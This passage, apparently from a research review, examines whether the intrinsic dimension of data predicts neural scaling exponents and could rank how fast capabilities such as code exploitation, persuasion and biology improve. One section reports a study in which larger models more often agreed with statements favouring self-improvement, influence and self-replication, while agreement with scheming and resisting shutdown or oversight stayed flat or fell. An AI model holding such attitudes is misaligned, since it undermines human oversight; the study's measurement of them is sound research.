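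The argument is strongest for image networks, where the whole output of a layer counts as one point. For language models, Schulte and Rügamer measured only the last token's activations. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into those activations, so their dimension might really grow even though the dimension of the whole passage does not.

Another objection is specific to text. Mathematicians define dimension by what happens at ever smaller distances, but a finite number of passages gives only separate points, which have dimension zero. A forecaster can reasonably reply that the useful quantity is the dimension at the scale where models are currently improving. Every measurement then has to come with a scale, and the theory does not specify which one to use.

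The estimates seem to reflect something real, because they vary across layers in similar ways in independently trained models. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely follow an entropy measure of how evenly the variation in the activations is spread over different directions. Variation on a curved surface with few dimensions can be spread over many directions, so this measure can change without a change in the d of the scaling formula.

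### Comparing one subject with another

A forecaster who only wants a ranking may not need the true dimension if the errors affect every subject equally. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) show in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* how easily that condition can fail.

Osman and colleagues first compared passages ending in a noun with passages ending in a preposition. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer of the model, which seems natural because nouns can mean many more things. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 passages for each word, the order reversed and prepositions had the higher dimension.

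The cause is that activations for the same word cluster together. Suppose a sample of N passages has n different final words, each ending N/n passages. If the estimator uses fewer than N/n neighbours, they can all belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how one word varies with its context. If it uses many more, most of the neighbours belong to other words, and the estimate describes how the words differ from one another. The change begins when the number of neighbours, k, equals N/n.

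In the first comparison, N was 10,000 and k was 128. Each preposition had about 230 passages on average, so a passage's neighbours could all share its preposition. Each noun had only about four, so nearly all of a passage's neighbours had other nouns, and the two estimates therefore measured different things. The formula correctly predicted the change in all eight language models that Osman and colleagues tested.

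Specialised text may form tighter clusters than general text, which makes it harder to compare the intrinsic dimension of data for different dangerous capabilities. Exploit code repeats a small stock of keywords and brackets, biology papers contain many rare names, and persuasive dialogue uses ordinary vocabulary. A forecaster would have to match the samples for variety of words, length of context and number of passages before comparing them. Even then, the samples might cluster differently because of differences that nobody had thought to match.

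#### A ranking by genre

The closest thing to a published comparison of two of these subjects is a study by Pedashenko and colleagues, who measured the intrinsic dimension of many kinds of writing. They estimated it from the length of the shortest network connecting all the data points. This length grows faster with the number of points when the dimension is high.

Scientific and technical texts had the lowest average dimensions, about 7.5 to 8, and biomedical papers from PubMed were the lowest of all. News and encyclopedia articles came next, at 8 to 9. Opinion pieces, essays and fiction had the highest, at 9 to 10.5. The last group included a source labelled "cmv", apparently the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people try to change others' opinions.

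At face value, this suggests that performance will improve faster on biology than on persuasion. The order of the genres was nearly the same with three different models, so the measurement is at least repeatable.

These measurements are still a poor basis for a forecast, because each describes the variation within a single text, and the GPT-2 results show that this reveals little about variation across a whole subject. A biology paper may keep to one topic and repeat its terms while the field varies widely. Pedashenko and colleagues found that dimension falls when sentences repeat each other's words and rises with a more varied vocabulary. When they altered a model's activations as it wrote, the features linked to low dimension made the text more formal and academic, and those linked to high dimension made it more personal and emotional. A dry argument and a heartfelt one could therefore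 have different dimensions even if they were equally persuasive. Pedashenko and colleagues also warn against treating dimension as a general measure of difficulty.

### What counts as the data of a task

Even a perfect estimator would need the right points. Researchers can collect published exploits, biology papers and records of persuasive conversations, but these are samples of writing connected with a task. Succeeding at the task involves other things:

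- **Code exploitation** is a process of trial and error. An attacker runs the target program, studies its response and tries again, while the published exploit usually records only the final version.
- **Persuasion** depends on what the other person believes and how they reply. The same message may convince one reader and annoy another.
- **Laboratory biology** depends on physical results and practical skill, much of which never reaches a published paper.

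A forecaster could instead use records of whole attempts, including the program's responses or the other person's replies. But records of models' attempts would change as the models improved, as they do in reinforcement learning. Records of successful human attempts avoid this problem, though a model may succeed in a different way.

The manifold also depends on what the model has to predict. An ordinary language model's activations relate to next-token prediction, so a researcher measuring the intrinsic dimension of finding flaws in code would want a model trained to find them.

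This weakens the case for measuring dimension before any model has the capability. A model that can't tell safe code from vulnerable code may give both nearly the same activations. The measurement would then miss the directions that matter for exploitation, and the task would look simpler than it is. A model whose activations contain those directions may already have part of the capability.

A subject may also consist of several surfaces with different dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that in image collections, different categories of object have different estimated dimensions. Under one standard definition, the dimension of such a collection is that of its highest-dimensional part, but the usual estimators average over all the points. If most of a biology collection were simple and a small part were very complex, the average would mostly reflect the simple part, even though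 the complex part could be the one that matters for misuse.

Test questions are a more controlled substitute because each has a definite answer, but their dimension depends on the wording of the prompt. Joshi and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the dimension in the final layer, although the task was unchanged. Their final-layer estimates correlated only weakly with a model's accuracy, and the correlation disappeared among models that beat a simple baseline. They mostly left longer, open-ended answers for later work, though most dangerous tasks would require them.

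### The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning

Researchers also use "intrinsic dimension" to mean the smallest number of adjustable values needed to fine-tune a model for a task. This number describes changes to the model's parameters, while the dimension in the scaling formula describes variation in the data, so a low value of one isn't evidence of a low value of the other.

Researchers measure a task's intrinsic dimension by freezing the trained model and adjusting only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection spreads across all the model's parameters. They lengthen the list until the model reaches a chosen level, such as 90% of the performance they get by training every parameter. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) reports that 200 numbers were enough to reach that level on MRPC, a test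 of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Pretraining reduced the count, and larger models tended to need fewer numbers.

This measure of a task has two advantages. It defines the task by what counts as success, so nobody has to choose a body of text to represent it. With reinforcement learning, it can also include actions and their results, which a collection of documents leaves out.

But the count depends heavily on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an eight-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 numbers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. The same task and model would therefore have a dimension of 13 with reinforcement learning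 and between 1,300 and 13,000 with supervised fine-tuning.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to hold the methods of school mathematics. The model must have learned nearly everything it needed in pretraining, and the fine-tuning mainly brought that ability out. A low count therefore shows that a particular model is already close to performing a task, not that the task is simple. A model that had never read any mathematics would presumably have needed far more numbers.

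The measure is also uninformative for a capability that no model has. If full fine-tuning raised a model's success at writing exploits from zero to 4%, reaching 90% of that performance would mean a success rate of 3.6%. The number of values needed to reach 3.6% would reveal little about how many are needed to write exploits reliably. Measuring the task's intrinsic dimension would also require training a model to do the dangerous task, whereas measuring data dimension only requires running a model on the data.

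Fine-tuning dimension is therefore a better measure of a task in one respect, because it is based on performance rather than on text about the subject. It cannot replace d in the scaling formula, since no accepted theory connects it to the exponent and it changes as models grow. It could be more useful for judging how near a model is to a capability threshold. If very small changes could make a model good at a harmful task, the model's developer would have reason to treat the capability as almost present, whatever the dimension of the data.

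## Whether measured dimension predicts scaling exponents

A biased measure of dimension could still be useful if it predicted scaling exponents. To test this, researchers estimate the dimension from a model's activations, measure the exponent by training models of several sizes or on several amounts of data, and check whether the dimension predicts the exponent. The agreement is best in tasks designed for this test, weaker for photographs, and weakest for text.

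### Networks that copy other networks

In a teacher-student experiment, one network learns to reproduce another network's answers, so the experimenter decides how many inputs matter. Sharma and Kaplan gave each teacher random parameters and 20 inputs, then kept 2 to 19 of those inputs and set the rest to zero. They trained students of different sizes on an unlimited supply of new examples. For each number of inputs kept, they fitted a power law to the students' losses and estimated the dimension from 12,000 activation vectors in the last hidden layer.

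The estimated dimension was very close to 4/α_N throughout, for both squared error and cross-entropy. It was usually slightly lower than the number of inputs, perhaps because the estimator underestimates dimension or because a random teacher's output depends little on some inputs. The exponent followed the estimate more closely than it followed the number of inputs, which is encouraging because forecasters would have only the estimate.

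Sharma and Kaplan also tested the formula's numerator, which should change with the loss. They trained student networks on a task with a dimension d of about 7, using losses based on several powers p of the error, and the scaling exponent followed 2p/d as predicted.

Tasks made of independent parts also matched the theory. A six-input function alone had a measured dimension of 5.3 and a 4/α_N of 4.9. When Sharma and Kaplan added an independent three-input function, the measured dimension rose to roughly the sum of the two functions' dimensions, but 4/α_N stayed close to its value for the larger function. The same pattern held for a sum of three three-input functions.

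Bahri and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for data, varying the number of training examples. They used teachers with two to nine inputs and students twice as wide. The exponent α_D was close to 4/d, where d was the number of inputs.

These are real predictions, because the theory fixed the constant in advance and the experiments covered many dimensions. But the experiments used random networks, which produce functions with no special structure, as the derivation assumes. They show that the theory is right about such functions, and a forecaster still needs evidence that the functions a model learns in persuasion or biology are similar.

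### Certain dimensions, wrong exponents

Particle physics offers a natural task whose dimension can be calculated instead of estimated. Some physicists train networks to approximate how likely a collision is to produce given particles with given momenta, because exact calculations are slow. The dimension d is the number of independent variables, which is 3n − 4 for a collision that produces n particles. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, studied collisions that produce a top quark, its antiparticle and a Higgs boson, so the dimension is 5 and the predicted exponent is 0.8.

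| What grew | What stayed fixed | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 100 training examples | 0.60 |
| Network size | 10,000 training examples | 1.00 |
| Network size | 100,000 training examples | 1.85 |
| Data | Networks of 100 to 1 million parameters | 1.73 to 1.93 |

The dimension measured in the last hidden layer was about 5 for all but the smallest networks and datasets, so the estimator worked. But when data were plentiful, the exponent was 1.85, more than twice the predicted value, and inferring the dimension from it would give 2.2 instead of 5.

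Bahl and colleagues treat 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, and their results are consistent with this except when the networks had only 100 examples. They expect 4/d to underestimate the data exponent in particular, because a network can often capture the curvature of the function around each training example as well as its slope. Under the formula 2β/d, an exponent of 1.85 at a dimension of 5 requires a smoothness β of 4.6, whereas Sharma and Kaplan assume 2. Predicting the exponent therefore requires knowing the smoothness as well as the dimension.

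The formula can also predict that error will fall faster than it does. Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, trained networks on the function y = x², which has one input. The predicted exponent is 4, so a tenfold increase in parameters should cut the error to a ten-thousandth. They measured an exponent of 1, which cuts it only to a tenth. They explain this by proposing that a wide network contains many small subnetworks that each approximate the function, and that averaging more of them reduces the error in proportion to 1/N. They have since called the theoretical part of the paper questionable but stand by the measurements.

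This result violates the lower bound. The derivation shows how to build a much better network of the same size, but training did not produce it. A low dimension therefore doesn't guarantee fast improvement, and a low dimension for pathogen biology would be a weaker warning than the theory suggests. Liu and Tegmark add that the formula works in some cases, including ReLU networks.

Another test in one dimension gave a quite different result. *A Horizon-Dependent Intrinsic-Dimension Theory of Scaling for Biological Forecasting*, a 2026 conference paper, extends the manifold theory to systems that change over time. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences between two states grow exponentially, so predicting further ahead requires finer detail about the present. The extended theory, called HORIZON, represents this as a dimension that rises with the length of the forecast.

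The researchers did 300 training runs on three simulated chaotic systems. They controlled the dimension with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, by setting the width of its bottleneck. At a width of 1, the exponent was 4.52, which is 13% above the predicted 4. But a match at one width cannot show that the exponent falls in proportion to 1/d. The result is also hard to reconcile with Liu and Tegmark's, because both tasks had a nominal dimension of 1 and yet one exponent was more than four times the other. The type of network and the training method must matter a great deal.

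The HORIZON paper also applies its theory to models of gene activity in single cells. It classifies several of them, including scGPT and Geneformer, as already past the point where scaling helps, which agrees with plateaus reported by other researchers. This test of the theory is the closest to biology. However, those reports predate the paper, and predicting gene activity has little in common with guiding someone through a laboratory procedure.

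#### A task with no dimension to measure

Some tasks have no intrinsic dimension. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. A network can solve the problem exactly using the clock's symmetry, and there is no smooth surface for it to divide into smaller patches. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) reports that the usual estimators return a plausible dimension anyway. The scaling exponent is steady for a given clock size but changes by about half across sizes, which the derivation does not predict.

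The paper recommends two checks before treating an estimate as a dimension. The ratios of neighbour distances should follow the distribution that the estimator assumes, and the estimate should stay the same when measured at a different scale. Estimates for language models would have difficulty passing the second check, because Sharma and Kaplan's figure for GPT-2 depended heavily on scale. Program code contains much exact, rule-based structure, so the warning may apply more to code exploitation than to persuasion.

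### Photographs and medical scans

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on real images using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained simple convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image, at a range of widths. The exponent matched 4/d "quite well". It is hard to tell how strongly this supports the theory, because the theory assumes unlimited data and even the smallest networks did better on their training images than on new ones. Sharma and Kaplan did not know how to estimate the resulting error in the exponent.

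They also cite other researchers' figures for CIFAR-10, an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8, which fit the formula exactly. However, those figures come from different networks, and the exponent describes the share of wrong answers rather than the loss. On three other image collections, the losses followed a power law less clearly.

Bahri and colleagues compared dimension and α_D on five standard datasets, using a small convolutional network and a Wide ResNet, a larger, more capable design. They call the relationship "less clear" than in the teacher-student experiments. The exponent also rose with network width before levelling off, so measuring it on networks that are too narrow would understate how quickly performance on a subject improves with more data.

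Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, made a larger comparison, using four collections of everyday images and seven of medical scans. They trained six convolutional networks on each collection to make a two-way choice, such as whether a breast scan showed cancer. Within each kind of image, the networks made larger errors on collections with a higher dimension. But at the same dimension and with the same number of training images, they did much worse on the scans than on everyday images.

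Konz and Mazurowski attribute at least part of the gap to what they call label sharpness, which measures how similar two images can be and still have different labels. A small tumour changes the correct answer but barely changes the scan, whereas photographs of different objects rarely look alike. To estimate sharpness, they took 1,000 images, compared every pair and found the largest difference in label per unit of distance. It was typically about 2.5 times as high for the scans. In their formula, the error is at most proportional to

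K · D^(−1/d)

where K is the sharpness and D the number of training images. Including K made the formula fit the results better, although they acknowledge that other differences between the two kinds of image may contribute.

K multiplies the power law, so it affects the prefactor, not the exponent. The main experiments provided little evidence about the exponent because the training sets ranged only from 500 to 1,750 images. For a dimension of 20, the formula predicts a fall of about 6% over that range. The study does show that dimension can order datasets of one kind but fail to order them across two kinds. Vulnerable code has sharp labels, as medical scans do, so comparing code exploitation with persuasion would also mean comparing two kinds of data.

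### The same inputs with different labels

Sharma and Kaplan define the data manifold by the task as well as the data, so two tasks on the same inputs could have different exponents. Bahri and colleagues tested something close to this by merging the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs, into broader ones (superclassing). The network then had to learn fewer distinctions from the same pictures.

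Changing the number of categories changed the loss but had no visible effect on α_D. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images strongly affected the exponent. Bahri and colleagues suggest that the network mostly learns the structure of the inputs, whatever the labels are.

If this held for code, repairing a program and exploiting it might share an exponent, because both begin with reading the same program. A forecaster could not then use dimension to tell whether defenders or attackers would benefit first, since that would depend on the prefactors and capability thresholds. The same would apply to other pairs of harmful and harmless skills that use the same material, such as designing a toxin and predicting whether a compound is toxic.

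The experiment is narrow evidence for such a broad conclusion. It used one collection and one type of network, and it measured only the scaling exponent for data. The broader categories were also related in meaning, so the network may have needed nearly the same visual features to distinguish them as to distinguish the narrower ones. Repairing and exploiting code differ in their inputs as well as their labels, because an attacker also uses the running system's responses, which a programmer fixing the flaw may never see.

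### Language models

Sharma and Kaplan tested language only once, by comparing GPT-2's measured dimension, over 90, with the 53 implied by the published exponent. The result is consistent with their inequality, but any dimension above 53 would have been. The first attention layer had a dimension of 50 to 80, a range that includes 53, but they excluded it because activations that early in the model do not yet reflect its prediction of the next token.

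#### Three collections of text

Havrilla and Liao compared predicted and measured exponents on three collections: OpenWebText, which consists of web pages; code in the database language SQL; and TinyStories. They trained models of 125 million parameters on datasets whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude. They also estimated each collection's dimension and put it into their formula for data, which with a β of 1 is

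α_D = 2/(2 + d)

The measured exponents all lay between 0.10 and 0.15. TinyStories had the highest, followed by SQL and then OpenWebText. The predictions were mostly too high, but within 0.02 of the measured values.

An error of 0.02 is large relative to the spread of the three exponents, which is less than 0.05. Guessing 0.125 for every collection, regardless of dimension, would never have been wrong by more than 0.025, although choosing that number requires knowing the range of the exponents, which Havrilla and Liao's formula did not require. An error of 0.02 also greatly changes the estimate of how much data is needed. Halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.10 and about 320 times as much with 0.12.

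Errors in the predicted exponents affect a ranking only if they change the order of the collections. If the errors were independent, they could swap any two collections whose exponents differ by less than 0.04, which would include at least one pair of neighbours here and possibly both. But the predictions tended to err in the same direction, and an equal error in every prediction leaves the order unchanged. Havrilla and Liao also found a lower dimension for TinyStories than for the other two collections, so the formula correctly predicted which of the three would scale fastest, though a random guess would be right a third of the time.

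The match also depends on choices made before the comparison. For OpenWebText, a dimension of 15.56 gives a predicted exponent of 0.114, while the wider model's dimension of 18.68 gives 0.097. That difference is nearly as large as the reported error. With Sharma and Kaplan's dimension of 90 for similar web text, the same formula would predict 0.02. If β were 2 instead of 1, a dimension of 15.56 would give 0.20.

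#### Model size

To predict the exponent for model size, Havrilla and Liao used the formula α_N = 2/d and two families of existing models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They describe these predictions as close but less accurate than the ones for data. The direction of the error is uncertain because they write in the text that the predictions are lower than the measured exponents, but the figure's caption swaps the symbols for predicted and measured values.

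Their other numbers suggest that the predictions were too high, at least for GPT-2. They used OpenWebText in place of GPT-2's training data, and a dimension of 15.56 gives a predicted exponent of 0.129, well above the published 0.076. The dimension would have to exceed 26 for the prediction to be too low. As possible explanations, they mention that the largest models may not have trained for long enough and that text is partly random. Both would flatten the measured curve and so push the measured exponent below the prediction.

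#### Tests with an adjustable constant

Zoubeirou a Mayaki compared scaling exponents with estimated dimensions for mixture-of-experts models trained on TinyStories, WikiText and OpenWebText. The estimated dimension was lowest for TinyStories. He calculated theoretical exponents for a range of smoothness values, β, and found that the measured exponents were "of comparable magnitude". This is a weak test, because the formula can produce any exponent with a suitable β. For a dimension of 15, a β of 0.75 gives an α_N of 0.10, and a β of 1.5 gives 0.20.

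Requiring a single β to explain scaling with both model size and data would still be a real test of the theory. The two estimates of β did not match exactly. Zoubeirou a Mayaki expected this because different sources of error dominate in each case, and he concludes that the theory is a reference point rather than a tight prediction. The experiments were also very small, with datasets ranging from 50,000 to 800,000 tokens.

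A small study, *Predicting Neural Scaling Laws from Data Geometry*, used the formula α_D = s/d, where s is a constant that stands for smoothness. It fitted s on ordinary text, obtained about 4.5, and then used the same value to predict exponents for three other kinds of data.

| Data | Error in the predicted exponent |
|---|---|
| Scientific text | 6% |
| Code | 18% |
| Tables | 24% |

The predictions for scientific text, code and tables are genuine because the researchers had already fixed the constant. They also found that adding noise to the data steadily raised the dimension and lowered the exponent. This experiment is better evidence than a comparison of existing datasets, which can differ in many other ways.

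The study reports that code and tables both behave as if s were about 3.6 to 3.8, and treats this as a sign that structured data are less smooth. If so, comparing code with text by dimension alone is biased towards code. Suppose code had a dimension of 10 and persuasive writing a dimension of 11. With an s of 4.5 for both, code would have the higher exponent, 0.45 against 0.41. With an s of 3.8 for code, its exponent would be 0.38, lower than that of persuasive writing. To correct for this, a forecaster would need to know s for each subject, but the study obtained s from measured exponents, which the forecast is supposed to replace.

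### The effect of irreducible loss

All these comparisons depend on measuring the exponent accurately. Researchers often measure it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of model size. This works for a teacher-student task, where a perfect student would have no loss. Text has irreducible loss, which doesn't shrink as models grow, so the total loss flattens and the fitted line is too shallow. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving irreducible loss out of the fit can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

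For example, with the Chinchilla constants (an irreducible loss of 1.82 and a true exponent of 0.35), total loss falls from 2.61 at 100 million parameters to 2.17 at one billion. On a log-log plot, a straight line through those two points has a slope of only 0.08. Between one billion and ten billion parameters, the slope drops to 0.04. Using the formula 4/α_N, a forecaster would infer a dimension of about 50 from the smaller models and about 100 from the larger ones, although the true exponent gives 11.

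The mistake can also make subjects appear to differ when they don't. The table compares two hypothetical subjects whose excess loss falls in the same way.

| Irreducible loss | Loss at 100 million parameters | Loss at 1 billion parameters | True exponent | Exponent from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | 2.61 | 2.17 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The more predictable subject appears to improve more than twice as fast. Code is often more repetitive than prose, so a forecaster who fitted straight lines could easily conclude that code improves faster when only its irreducible loss is lower.

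Havrilla and Liao fitted straight lines to the total loss, so their measured exponents of 0.10 to 0.15 are probably too low. Predictions that now look slightly too high might really be too low. For TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues predicted an exponent of 0.185 from the statistics of the text and measured exponents close to that. Since 0.185 is above Havrilla and Liao's entire range, the two teams disagree even on the exponent that dimension is supposed to predict.

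#### Dimensions inferred from published exponents

Different estimates of the scaling exponent imply different dimensions. By the formula 4/α_N, OpenAI's 2020 exponent for language, 0.076, implies a dimension of about 53, while the original Chinchilla exponent, 0.34, implies about 12. Miñoza and colleagues use 2/α_N, which halves both figures. Part of the gap between the exponents may exist because OpenAI's 2020 formula for predicting loss from model size left out irreducible loss.

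Direct measurements range from about 7 to over 90, and there are four inferred values to compare them with, so a researcher looking for agreement can find it. For example, a dimension of 13 is close to the 12 inferred from Chinchilla, and Sharma and Kaplan's 7 for a single passage is close to half that value. Such a match is evidence only if the researcher chose the estimator, sample, formula and exponent before seeing the result.

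### How much of the agreement is prediction

The studies use different formulas. The table shows the data exponent that each formula gives for a dimension of 15.

| Study | Formula for α_D | Value when d is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Bahri and colleagues | 4/d | 0.27 |
| Havrilla and Liao | 2/(2 + d) | 0.12 |
| *A Horizon-Dependent Intrinsic-Dimension Theory* | 2/d | 0.13 |
| *Predicting Neural Scaling Laws from Data Geometry* | 4.5/d | 0.30 |

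The highest value is about two and a half times the lowest. Each formula has a justification, either from assumptions about smoothness or from a fit to earlier data, but they cannot all be right for the same text measured in the same way. Two of them came close to measured exponents, one on OpenWebText and the other on scientific text, which suggests that much of the agreement on language comes from the choice of constant, estimator and fitting method.

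Nearly all the teacher-student results match the formula's predictions. The physics and y = x² experiments are equally clean, but they show that the formula can be wrong by a factor of two to four even when the dimension is certain. For text, the evidence best supports the modest claim that models tend to improve faster on collections with a clearly lower dimension, at least when the collections are of a similar kind. The noise experiments and the TinyStories results both suggest this, but neither shows that dimension can distinguish subjects as close together as SQL and web pages.

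A ranking is easier to predict correctly than an exponent, but the published tests on text are too small to check a ranking. Each covers three or four kinds of data, and a random guess would put three in the right order one time in six, and four one time in 24. With six kinds, the chance falls to one in 720. A university group could afford to test six at the scale of Havrilla and Liao's experiments. It would have to publish the measured dimensions and the predicted order before training the models.

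## Whether subjects improve at different rates during pretraining

Dimension can rank subjects only if their rates of improvement differ. If Liu and Gore are right that current language models all have exponents near one-third, there are no differences to rank. The published tests of dimension on text covered too few subjects to show whether the rates differ. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models to compare how quickly performance improves on different kinds of text. Their results are a useful check on both dimension and a simpler predictor, the amount of relevant text in the training data, although they did not measure dimension itself.

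### Comparing two rates

Held and colleagues trained 85 transformers on each of three text collections. CommonPile contains openly licensed text, including a lot of academic writing and public legal documents. DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC combines web text with synthetic rewordings of it. The compute budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations, far below those of commercial models. At each budget, they tried a range of model sizes, giving smaller models more text to keep total compute the same. They then fitted the trend to the best combination of model size and amount of text at each budget.

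They assume that loss on any test falls as a power of compute, F. Dividing the loss on one subject by the loss on a baseline subject then gives another power law:

G(F) = γF^Δβ

The constant γ captures the initial gap between the subjects. Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the other subject's. (Here β is a scaling exponent for compute, not a measure of smoothness.) The other subject is catching up with the baseline if Δβ is negative and falling behind if it is positive.

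The formula leaves out irreducible loss, so, like a straight-line fit, it can show a difference in rates where none exists. This matters a good deal for ordinary prose but little for exam questions, where a perfect model would have almost no loss.

### Academic subjects converge

MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Held and colleagues sorted them into STEM subjects, humanities, social sciences and a miscellaneous group that includes health and business. The table shows how far each group lagged behind STEM at the smallest and largest budgets.

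| Training data | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29%, then within 5% | 16%, then within 5% | 19%, then within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21%, then 12% | 8%, then 2% | 4%, then level |
| Nemotron-CC | 21%, then 4% | 9%, then level | 8%, then level |

Subjects clearly improve at different rates. On Nemotron-CC, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities, which implies exponents of about 0.10 and 0.15.

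Neither predictor explains why humanities improved faster than STEM. Pedashenko and colleagues measured lower dimensions in scientific text than in essays and opinion pieces, so STEM should have improved faster, though their figures describe variation within single texts. The amount of relevant data does not seem to explain it either, because Held and colleagues describe legal and philosophical text as sparse in the web collections. The amount of data better explains the differences between collections. The humanities gap narrowed by at least 24 points on CommonPile, which has more legal and philosophical text, but by only 17 on Nemotron-CC and 9 on DCLM.

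Some of the convergence may come from the test format. The prompt lists the possible answers, and the loss covers the full text of the correct one, so a model can reduce its loss in every subject by learning to copy an option. Held and colleagues had good reason to choose this format, because scale explained 61% of the variation in loss, compared with 28% when they scored only the letter of the answer. But a general skill like copying would make the subjects converge without showing how quickly models learn law or physics.

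A Romanian quiz gives a similar order. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes Romanian language models of several sizes, all trained on the same data. Quiz accuracy rose by 13 to 26 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, depending on the category. History, geography, sport and cinema gained the most, while science and technology gained the least. The paper lists corpus frequency among the possible causes but cannot separate it from the others.

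### Varieties of English diverge

Held and colleagues also measured loss on the written part of the International Corpus of English, which samples educated writing from different countries according to a common plan. Loss fell on every variety of English, but at different rates. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canada, widened by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lanka and by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigeria, and barely changed for Singapore.

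These small differences were enough to change the order. In the smallest models trained on CommonPile, loss was higher on Singaporean English than on Nigerian English, but this reversed at 6 × 10^19 operations. Ranking the two by their loss in the smallest models would not have predicted the reversal.

Across ten varieties of English, the slopes correlated with the number of English speakers online in each country when researchers compiled the corpus, at between 0.82 and 0.84 depending on the training data. Initial loss did not clearly correlate with the number of speakers, so irreducible loss is an unlikely explanation for the pattern. A variety that improved slowly only because its text was less predictable would also have started with a higher loss.

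This is the study's best evidence that the amount of relevant data determines the rate of improvement. The evidence is indirect because the number of speakers is used as a proxy for the amount of text, and ten countries are a small sample. Intrinsic dimension doesn't obviously explain why Nigerian prose would improve more slowly than Canadian prose, but nobody seems to have measured the dimension of either.

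Held and colleagues then varied model size and data separately. When only model size grew, the varieties diverged much as before. When a model with 40 million parameters was trained on more text, all the varieties improved in parallel. Dimension should affect the exponents for both model size and data, but a small model with plentiful data may be in Bahri and colleagues' variance-limited regime, where every subject has the same exponent whatever its dimension. The parallel improvement is therefore not evidence for or against either predictor.

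### Agreement with risky statements

The study's AI risk results measure agreement with written statements rather than dangerous capabilities. Held and colleagues used question sets from Anthropic to test whether a model shares particular attitudes, such as wanting more computing power or being willing to deceive a user to help them. They grouped the attitudes into five clusters and recorded the average probability that each model gave to the risky answer.

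Models trained with more compute were more likely to agree with statements about self-improvement, influence and self-replication. Agreement with statements about scheming and incorrigibility (resisting shutdown, changes to the model's goals or human oversight) mostly stayed flat or fell. For each tenfold increase in compute, the probability of an incorrigible answer fell by 0.03 percentage points on CommonPile, 0.29 on DCLM and 0.39 on Nemotron-CC. The probability of a scheming answer never changed by more than 0.06 points.

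The influence cluster consists of statements about wanting popularity, wealth, power or a large following. A model can endorse all of them and still be unable to persuade anyone. Similarly, a model can agree with a statement about self-replication without having the technical skill to copy itself to another computer.

Training data may explain part of the pattern, because people often write about wanting to be cleverer or more popular. The split between the clusters was mild on CommonPile and sharper on the two web collections, so the type of text seems to matter. The intrinsic dimension formula gives no prediction here, because it describes how quickly a model approaches the correct answer, and the training data contains no correct answer to a question about what a model wants.

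### Knowledge, code and reasoning

Held and colleagues' comparisons leave out code. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) compares code with factual questions at nine computing budgets, using 19 sets of test questions. At a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for code.

The cause could have been the training data, which contained about 58% fact-rich documents and 20% code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80% and the share of fact-rich text from 22% to 85%. Adding relevant text increased the best model size for both skills. But when the shares were equal, the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code because a model has to store each one separately.

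So the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. But the experiment does not show that the exponents differ, because Roberts and colleagues varied the data at only one budget. In the usual scaling formula, with prefactors A for model size and B for data, the best combination at a fixed budget satisfies

α_N · A/N^α_N = α_D · B/D^α_D

Different prefactors can therefore shift the best size even when both exponents are the same.

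#### Code compared with general text

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted the exponents using 117 models trained on code. The table compares their results with the fit to Chinchilla by Besiroglu and colleagues. The last two columns show how much each resource must increase to halve its term in the loss.

| Training text | α_N | α_D | Parameters needed | Data needed |
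|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.49 | 0.30 | 4 times as many | 10 times as much |
| General text | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 times as many | 6.5 times as much |

Code improves faster than general text as models grow, but more slowly as data grows. A single intrinsic dimension, d, cannot easily produce both results. If both exponents equal 4/d, code would have about 8 dimensions judged by model size and about 13 judged by data, compared with about 11 for general text on either measure. To predict which subject would improve faster, a forecaster would have to know whether developers were going to increase model size or data.

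Havrilla and Liao's formulas fit the code results better. They imply an α_D of 0.33 when α_N is 0.49, and the measured value is 0.30. Since the same relation fails for general text, the conflict may come from the Chinchilla fit or from differences between the two experiments. Luo and colleagues warn that their constants depend on their set-up. A more flexible formula, with no irreducible loss and a data exponent that changes with model size, fitted their results slightly better.

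#### Seven programming languages

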